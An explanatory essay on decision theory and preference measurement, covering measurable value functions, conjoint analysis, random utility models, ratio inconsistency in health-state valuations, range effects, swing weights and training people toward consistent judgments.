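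The gap between the scales can be large. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, where 0 is comparable to death and 1 is perfect health, and lives last up to 50 years. She would say that a quality of 0.6 gives half the improvement from 0.2 to 1.

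A conjoint procedure instead finds the quality level for which she would give up as many years to move from 0.2 to that level as to move from that level to 1. That level is about 0.45, and she would give up 40 years for each step. Fifty years at 0.2 are as good to her as 10 years at 0.45, and 50 years at 0.45 are as good as 10 years at 1. She has made no mistake in either task. But 0.45 is not her halfway point in strength of preference, because with length of life held constant, she thinks the step from 0.45 to 1 is more than twice as large as the step from 0.2 to 0.45.

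### When the two scales agree

Smith and Dyer call a function measurable if it represents both a person's ranking and the strength of her preferences. In 1979, Dyer and Rakesh Sarin showed under what conditions an additive function is measurable. The ranking must satisfy independence, including independence of trade-offs, and judged differences must satisfy two further conditions.

One condition, difference consistency, requires that if a person prefers x to y, she thinks moving to x from something worse than both is a bigger improvement than moving to y from the same place. This is hard to dispute. The other, difference independence, is more demanding. It requires that an improvement on one attribute seem equally large whatever the levels of the others, though this need hold for only one attribute. The imagined person fails this condition because better health matters more to her in a longer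 life.

Luce and Tukey's theorem lets us build the scale without asking about strength of preference. But we need such questions to know whether the scale's gaps show how much more the job-seeker prefers one salary to another. In the job example, we would have to ask whether a rise from $40,000 to $44,000 matters as much with a 60-minute commute as with a 40-minute one. The economist Mark Machina wrote that, if asked to compare strengths of preference, he would reply "by asking what it meant". Smith and Dyer report that in Dyer's experience people are quite willing to make these comparisons.

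Practitioners rely on judged differences more than they admit. In a study for the US Air Force, Parnell and colleagues (1998) scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, after teams had agreed on the shape of the curve for each attribute. Smith saw this as an ordinary additive model, justified by independence alone. Dyer replied that anyone who sets the curve for one attribute without trading it against another is assuming a measurable function, because the curve's shape depends on the sizes of the gaps between levels, which a ranking does not determine. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the full conjoint procedure for finding midpoints, and even there the subjects may have ignored the second attribute.

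This shortcut can produce the wrong choice as well as the wrong curve. Ignoring consumption, the person who multiplies quality by the square root of length prefers 50 years at a quality of 0.4 (worth about 2.8) to 5 years in perfect health (about 2.2). An analyst might ask her for midpoints on each attribute separately, rescale each curve from 0 to 1 and average the two with equal weights. The 50 years would then score about 0.63 and the 5 years about 0.66, so the analyst would recommend the option she likes less.

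Smith wondered whether willingness to pay could replace judgments of strength. A doctor who finds $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor would give up $20,000 to be in Los Angeles. If the amount is the same at every salary, we can add such amounts and describe the shapes of the curves without mentioning strength of preference. But Dyer pointed out that this condition assumes difference independence and makes utility proportional to money. The job-seeker violates it even though her ranking is additive, since avoiding the same 20 minutes is worth $4,000, $6,000 or $9,000 to her, depending on her salary.

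### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis also separates an option into attributes, but it estimates their contributions statistically. A researcher chooses the attributes and their levels, combines the levels into profiles, and asks people to rate, rank or choose between the profiles. The estimated contribution of each level is called its part-worth. A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare uses handheld GPS devices with four attributes, including battery life and price, each with two levels. Consumers rate the resulting 16 profiles out of 100.

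With only battery life and price, one respondent's ratings might be:

| Battery life | $150 | $250 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 32 hours | 85 | 59 | 72 |
| Average | 72.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 |

The longer battery life raises the average rating by 27 points, and the lower price raises it by 28. Measured from the overall average of 58.5, the part-worths are +13.5 and −13.5 for battery life, and +14 and −14 for price. The predicted rating for the device with the longer battery life and the lower price is 58.5 + 13.5 + 14 = 86, and its actual rating is 85. The other predictions are also within a point. If the value of money is roughly constant over this range, the extra 20 hours are worth about $96 to this respondent.

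These sums assume that the ratings form an interval scale, which conjoint measurement was meant to establish. The longer battery life adds 25 points at the lower price and 29 at the higher one. This 4-point difference might be random error, a quirk in how the respondent uses the rating scale or a real interaction between the attributes, and four ratings are too few to tell which. They are also too few to test double cancellation, which needs three levels of each attribute.

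Larger studies often use designs that cannot test the additive assumption. Seven attributes with three levels each give 2,187 profiles, so researchers show people a carefully chosen fraction. Suppose GPS devices vary in battery life, price and screen, with two levels of each, and a researcher uses only four of the eight profiles, chosen so that each pair of levels from two different attributes appears once. If people especially like a long battery life combined with a low price, the analysis will attribute that preference to the screen. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, complain that almost all published applications use designs with few profiles, most of which assume additivity. Estimates of what people would pay can change greatly when the researcher allows for interactions between attributes.

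Early users of conjoint measurement had good reason to look for a less strict method, because people's rankings generally violate at least one axiom. The theory does not include random error, so it has no criterion for how many violations are too many. A respondent whose rankings violate double cancellation may have non-additive preferences or may have answered carelessly. Averaging over many ratings reduces the effect of carelessness, but it also hides the violations that would have shown that the assumed rule was wrong.

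Accurate predictions do not show that people combine attributes additively either. Researchers often check their part-worths by predicting the same people's answers to profiles left out of the estimation. Louviere and colleagues object that this measures only how reliably people answer the survey. They also cite research from the 1970s showing that simple models can predict well without describing how people decide. Additive and multiplicative rules rank two options the same way whenever one is at least as good as the other on every attribute, and often when neither is, so an additive model can make many correct predictions about someone who multiplies.

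### Choices with random error

Most conjoint studies now ask for choices instead of ratings. In *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train describe the method as choice from hypothetical menus designed to mimic a market. Political scientists use it too. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a typical design, in which respondents choose between candidates with randomly assigned party, gender, education and region.

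*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) treats "choice-based conjoint" and "discrete choice experiment" as two names for the same thing. Louviere and colleagues think this is a mistake, because choice experiments rest on random utility theory, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 and the economist Daniel McFadden extended. In this theory the utility of an option is V + ε, where V depends on its attributes and ε covers everything the researcher cannot explain. The person chooses the option with the highest total. Under McFadden's assumptions about ε, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

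P = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂).

If V₁ exceeds V₂ by 2, for example, the person chooses option 1 about 88% of the time. The model therefore allows for occasional choices of option 2, which would be inconsistencies in conjoint measurement.

Louviere and colleagues go further and describe conjoint measurement as a theory about numbers, not about human behaviour. That seems unfair, since double cancellation makes a definite prediction about what a person will prefer, which the job-seeker's preferences could prove wrong. Random utility theory also does not explain why attributes should add up. The standard model assumes that V is a weighted sum of the attributes, so it needs the same independence of trade-offs.

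The model infers the sizes of utility differences from how often people choose each option, but Savage's example of the boy, the pony and the two bicycles already cast doubt on that inference. Random utility theory can account for the boy's choices if the two bicycles share most of their random component, but the measured differences then depend on what the researcher assumes about ε. Louviere and colleagues stress the related problem that estimated part-worths shrink as the random component grows. Two groups with identical preferences will therefore seem to differ in how much they care if one of them answers less consistently. Ratios of part-worths avoid this problem, so a study can more safely estimate how much money makes up for a longer commute than how strongly people feel about the money or the commute.

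The same reasoning lets researchers compare surveys with real markets. If people make the same trade-offs in both, the two sets of part-worths should be proportional, even if choices in one setting are more erratic. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa tested for proportionality in 1990 with data on travel between Dutch cities and could not reject it. Louviere and colleagues report that researchers have since run dozens of such tests, and that the part-worths are often close to proportional.

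Proportional part-worths are not enough to forecast sales. Shoppers face distractions that a survey removes, so their choices are often more erratic. If the random component is twice as large in the shop, the option that 88% of respondents chose in the survey will attract only 73% of buyers. Researchers therefore need some data on real purchases to rescale the survey results before predicting market share.

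## How well people's judgments meet the assumptions

### Ratings and judged differences

Baron and colleagues tested whether the distances people mark on an analog scale match the differences they see between conditions. They asked 20 people, most of them students in Philadelphia, to rate conditions and to compare the differences between them. The scale measured how bad a condition is, from no impairment (0) to being both blind and deaf (1).

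Nineteen of the 20 people judged that it is worse for a blind person to become deaf as well than for someone with no impairment to become blind. On a scale from 0 (no impairment) to 1 (blind and deaf), this puts blindness below 0.5. Yet 19 of the 20 rated it at 0.5 or more, and 16 of those at 0.6 or more, even though they had just read that a bigger change should take up a larger interval on the scale.

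The paper's sample question is worded slightly differently and asks whether becoming deaf is worse for a person with no impairment or for a blind person. Anyone who thinks it is worse for the blind person should give blindness and deafness ratings that add up to less than 1. The mean ratings were 0.75 and 0.73, so the conflict remains with either wording.

Baron and colleagues trust the judged differences here, because sight and hearing can partly substitute for each other in communication, and a person who loses both can use neither. They suspect that the ratings reflect diminishing sensitivity, in which the first losses from normal health look large and further losses seem to add less. That would also help explain why a cyst on the hand came out as 8% as bad as death.

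People also tend to spread their answers over whatever scale they are given. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, had 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam rate six states of back pain and rheumatism between death and full health. Four states were the same for everyone, and the other two differed between two groups. One of the shared states ranked above two others in the first group and above three in the second. Its mean rating was 0.62 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, although the students were told to make distances reflect strength of preference. The shared states that kept their rank received almost the same ratings in both groups. How much better a state is than death cannot depend on which other states are on the list, so these ratings fail as a measure of differences.

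Judged differences are also open to doubt. In his 1997 review, Baron describes an experiment by Varey and Kahneman about three people who carry a 30-pound suitcase for 200, 550 and 900 yards. Most respondents thought the second person's overall discomfort was closer to the third's than to the first's, which implies that going from 200 to 550 yards adds more discomfort than going from 550 to 900. But when asked directly which of these stretches would be worse for someone walking it, most of the same respondents chose the later one. Baron suspects that the first wording brought to mind a general belief that people get used to things. So when ratings conflict with judged differences, that does not prove the ratings are wrong, though in the case of blindness there is an independent reason to think they are.

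### Ratio inconsistency

The 20 people also said how many times as bad one condition was as another, a method called magnitude estimation. If being blind and deaf is four times as bad as being blind, then blindness is 0.25 times as bad as being blind and deaf. On average, their answers put blindness at 0.174, compared with about 0.75 on the analog scale. Baron and colleagues suggest that people give high numbers to whichever condition they have to rate, whether it is the better or the worse of the two.

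The magnitude estimates did not fit one another either. On average, people judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 as bad as total blindness. Multiplying the two figures gives

0.138 × 0.174 = 0.024,

so blindness in one eye should be 0.024 as bad as being blind and deaf. When people compared those two conditions directly, the answer was 0.106, more than four times as high. This mismatch between a direct comparison and the product of the comparisons that link it is ratio inconsistency. In general, people's most extreme comparisons are not extreme enough.

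Person trade-offs, which ask how many cures of a milder condition equal 10 cures of a worse one, have the same problem. The mean answers implied that blindness in one eye was 0.31 as bad as blindness, and blindness 0.38 as bad as being blind and deaf. If the answers were consistent, blindness in one eye would be about 0.12 (0.31 × 0.38) as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct comparison gave 0.24. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, found that none of 39 students met even a minimum standard of ratio consistency. Choosing conditions closer together in severity did not improve consistency.

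One explanation is that people answer according to what they think is fair. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim to treatment might always equate 10 cures of one condition with 10 cures of another. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first might equate curing one sicker patient with curing ten less sick patients in every comparison. If she gives that answer for condition A against B and for B against C, consistency requires 100 to 1 for A against C, but she will again say 10 to 1.

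Fairness affects choices between groups of patients. Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, gave 113 students a choice between two policies. The first would move one group from fair to good health and another from poor to fair. The second would leave the first group in fair health and move the other from poor to good. If only utility differences count, the policies are equally good, because the two smaller gains add up to the larger one. Most students preferred the policy that helped both groups, which contradicts the assumption analysts make when they compute the value of a cure by subtracting one health utility from another.

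But this kind of fairness need not make ratios inconsistent. Suppose that, for whatever reason, a person values curing A ten times as much as curing B, and curing B ten times as much as curing C. Then she must value curing A a hundred times as much as curing C. Fairness makes her inconsistent only if the value she puts on a cure depends on which cure it is compared with.

Magnitude estimation also shows ratio inconsistency, even though it does not ask people to choose between patients. Baron and colleagues put each person trade-off straight after the matching magnitude estimate. Of the 20 people, 14 seemed content to treat the trade-off as a question about ratios, but their answers became no more consistent. *Value measurement in cost-utility analysis*, a 1998 experiment with 222 prospective jurors, similarly found that person trade-offs gave much the same utilities whether or not people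 had to decide whom to treat.

Baron and colleagues think insufficient adjustment is more likely. People may start from an earlier answer, or from the idea that two conditions are equally bad, and move too little from there. This would affect both magnitude estimates and person trade-offs, although nobody in these experiments observed the adjustment itself. Fairness probably still has a separate influence on person trade-offs. Researchers who use person trade-offs to study how people want to distribute health care, as in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, hope to measure that influence.

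### Prices and ranges that should not matter

Conjoint methods need people's trade-offs to stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that they can change. Most people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but most would not do so to save $5 on a $125 item. The $5 would buy the same things either way, but people seem to have judged the saving as a proportion of the price.

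Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, looked for this effect in three ways of measuring utility. He asked 53 people online to imagine buying a CD player, or a television that cost three times as much, from shops at different distances. They rated offers on a scale from 1 to 9, said how much money they would give up to save time or how much time they would give up to save money, and compared differences in price with differences in travelling time. Each task implied a value for an hour of their time.

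| Product | Price difference | Difference in travelling time | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD player | $90 to $100 | 30 to 90 minutes | $15.54 |
| CD player | $90 to $110 | 30 to 60 minutes | $24.06 |
| Television | $270 to $300 | 30 to 90 minutes | $25.83 |
| Television | $270 to $330 | 30 to 60 minutes | $56.47 |

If people valued time and money at a constant rate, all four figures would be the same. If they gave the same answer whatever the sizes of the differences, the last figure would be 12 times the first, because the price difference is six times as large and the time difference half as large. It was actually 3.6 times the first, so people took some account of the sizes but not nearly enough.

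The job-seeker who valued 20 minutes of travel at $4,000 on one salary and $9,000 on another could explain the difference by saying that money meant less to her once she had more of it. A television buyer can't give that explanation, because buying a television does not make anyone richer.

Willingness to pay had the same flaw. People valued an hour 1.8 to 2 times as much when buying the television as in the matching question about the CD player. In the ratings, an hour was worth about $20 at one price level and about $89 at the other. Baron's results section gives the higher figure for the lower prices, but his introduction and the other two tasks suggest the opposite, so the labels are probably reversed. Changing only the ranges of price and time made almost no difference to the ratings ($43.60 against $46.13).

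A second experiment, with 80 people, found nearly the reverse. Each screen showed four purchases. The first two set the range of prices, and the other two tested its effect. When people rated purchases one at a time, they favoured the cheaper option by 0.30 points if the range was narrow and the quicker option by 0.34 points if it was wide. Adding $100 to every price had no significant effect. When people compared two purchases directly, neither the range nor the extra $100 had a significant effect.

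Baron proposes that people judge a price or a time by its position between two reference points. The lower point is sometimes zero, which makes the overall price matter, and sometimes the lowest value on the screen, which makes the range matter. This account fits both experiments, but he devised it after seeing the results. Earlier studies had also disagreed. Jane Beattie and Baron mostly found no range effects in 1991, but Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found them in 1994.

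Some range effects are reasonable. A mark of 40 in an exam means more if nobody scored above 45, and a prize of $80 may disappoint someone who could have won $160. In other cases, an effect of range or price is a problem for conjoint analysis based on ratings, because the researcher chooses the levels. Using ratios of part-worths removes the effect of erratic answers, but if the ratio changes with the levels shown, it cannot provide a general price for an hour or a year of health. The null result for direct comparisons is more encouraging for studies that use choices.

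### Swing weights

Decision analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst available level to 1 for the best, and then ask people to weight the attributes. Each weight must depend on the range between the worst and best levels. If the jobs on offer differ by up to 20 days of holiday instead of 10, holiday should get about twice as much weight relative to salary.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people how much each attribute matters. People who rated importance directly ignored the range of values each attribute could take. With swing weights, people compared the whole change on one attribute with the whole change on another, saying, for example, that going from 5 to 25 days of holiday was worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000. In the trade-off method, they adjusted one of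 the ranges until the two changes mattered equally. The last two methods made people respond to the range, but too little.

An index of range sensitivity is 1 when people fully adjust their weights to the range of each attribute and 0 when they do not adjust them at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that Fischer found values of 0.12 for direct importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

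An index of 0.62 may not be good enough. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs only $200 more than a Cavalier and is better in every other way. Each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst car on the list to 10 for the best, so the $200 counts as the whole range of prices and the Cavalier wins by 7 to 3. With correctly adjusted weights, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

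Monat suggests setting the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine, so that the buyer's ordinary sense of importance can supply the weights. Baron prefers to state both ends of every interval and then check the answers against one another. Swing weights remain in use in health research. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 220 people in Germany complete a survey that includes swing weights, then complete it again two weeks later.

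### Training people to be consistent

Decision analysts expect people's first answers to conflict and ask them to reconsider. Baron and colleagues tried this in interviews with 22 people who completed both analog scales and person trade-offs. The interviewer pointed out ratio inconsistencies and explained that an insurer would not know which answer to use. The interviewer also asked which of two differences was larger and explained which side of 50 the rating should then fall on. People could revise their answers, and were asked whether the new numbers still reflected their true opinions. Almost everyone found it acceptable to try to make their answers consistent, though not everyone succeeded.

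On a logarithmic measure where 0 is perfect consistency, the mean size of the inconsistency fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for the analog scale and from 1.06 to 0.46 for person trade-offs. The average gap between the two methods' utilities also fell, from 0.187 to 0.151.

These interviews had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering twice. A further experiment with 60 students included one. Two groups were shown their ratio inconsistencies, one on the analog scale and the other in magnitude estimation, while the control group had no check. All three groups then answered questions about new conditions, switching from paralysis to sensory loss or the reverse. Mean inconsistency changed as follows.

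| Training | Analog scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|
| On the analog scale | 0.257 to 0.108 | 0.488 to 0.357 |
| On magnitude estimation | 0.188 to 0.153 | 0.520 to 0.143 |
| None | 0.216 to 0.242 | 0.477 to 0.604 |

Both trained groups improved on the method they had practised. They also improved somewhat on the other method, and this transfer was significant when Baron and colleagues combined the two groups. The students had evidently learned something more general than how to correct a particular set of numbers.

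In the third experiment in Baron's 2000 chapter, 63 participants used a computer to compare side effects of cancer treatment, such as nausea and hair loss, and could not continue until their answers were consistent. One question in each set halved the duration or probability of the milder side effect, which should also have halved its badness relative to the more severe one. At first the ratio was 0.526 instead of 0.5. Buttons marked "Increase" or "Decrease" then appeared beside the answers, and participants could choose which answers to change. Afterwards the ratio was 0.505.

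This result does not show that people's revised answers are right. Once the three answers are consistent, the ratio must equal the answer to the easiest question, which compares a side effect with half as much of itself. People had already answered that question with about a half. The experiment shows that they mostly kept that answer and revised their answers to the harder questions, which is sensible.

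The fourth experiment did not require its 58 participants to be consistent. They judged conditions in groups of three, first one comparison at a time and then with all three comparisons on the screen. Half of the later screens also suggested a consistent set of answers. In time trade-offs, the direct comparison initially differed from the product of the other two by a typical factor of 2.8. This fell to about 2 when people tried again with the three comparisons shown together, and to about 1.5 when they also saw suggestions. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the improvement therefore came without suggestions. The rest could have come from better judgment or from people copying the suggested answers.

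### An underlying scale or a constructed one

Baron and colleagues interpret the training results by supposing that people have an internal scale with the properties of utility, which some questions distort. If training removes the distortions, different methods should converge on the same numbers. Many psychologists, including Paul Slovic, think instead that people construct their values in response to questions. On this view, an interview that requires consistent answers will produce a consistent scale even if the person had none before.

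In 1997 Baron partly agreed, saying that people often lack the information to apply their values and so have to guess. Someone may care about wild animals without knowing what an oil spill does to sea otters. But he argued that a constructed answer can still approximate something the person values, and that it was too early to give up on improving the approximation.

As this theory predicts, the disagreement fell from 0.187 to 0.151, but about four-fifths of it remained. The fall seems to have come from lower analog ratings, the only change Baron and colleagues examined that predicted better agreement with person trade-offs. The reduction in ratio inconsistency did not predict it.

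Consistent ratios do not guarantee correct differences. Suppose one condition is 0.5 as bad as a second, the second is 0.5 as bad as a third, and the first is 0.25 as bad as the third. Squaring these ratios gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625, which are just as consistent, but now the second condition is only a quarter as bad as the third. Choosing between the two sets requires a judgment about differences.

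The interviewer did not tell people which difference was larger, so those who lowered a rating were making it consistent with another of their own judgments. The gain in agreement is therefore modest evidence that analog ratings are too high by people's own standards. The gain is much weaker evidence that people have a complete internal scale, since they could have corrected a few ratings that were clearly too high without having exact values for the rest.

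Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who recommend consistency checks, observe that people usually feel "fuzzier" about some answers than others, so the analyst can reach a coherent set without contradicting any strong feeling. But if the answers are fuzzy enough, several coherent sets would be equally acceptable, and which one a person reaches may depend on where she started. The order of the two methods made no difference in the interviews, which counts slightly in Baron's favour. A stronger test would randomly assign people different starting numbers and see whether the checks led them to the same scale.
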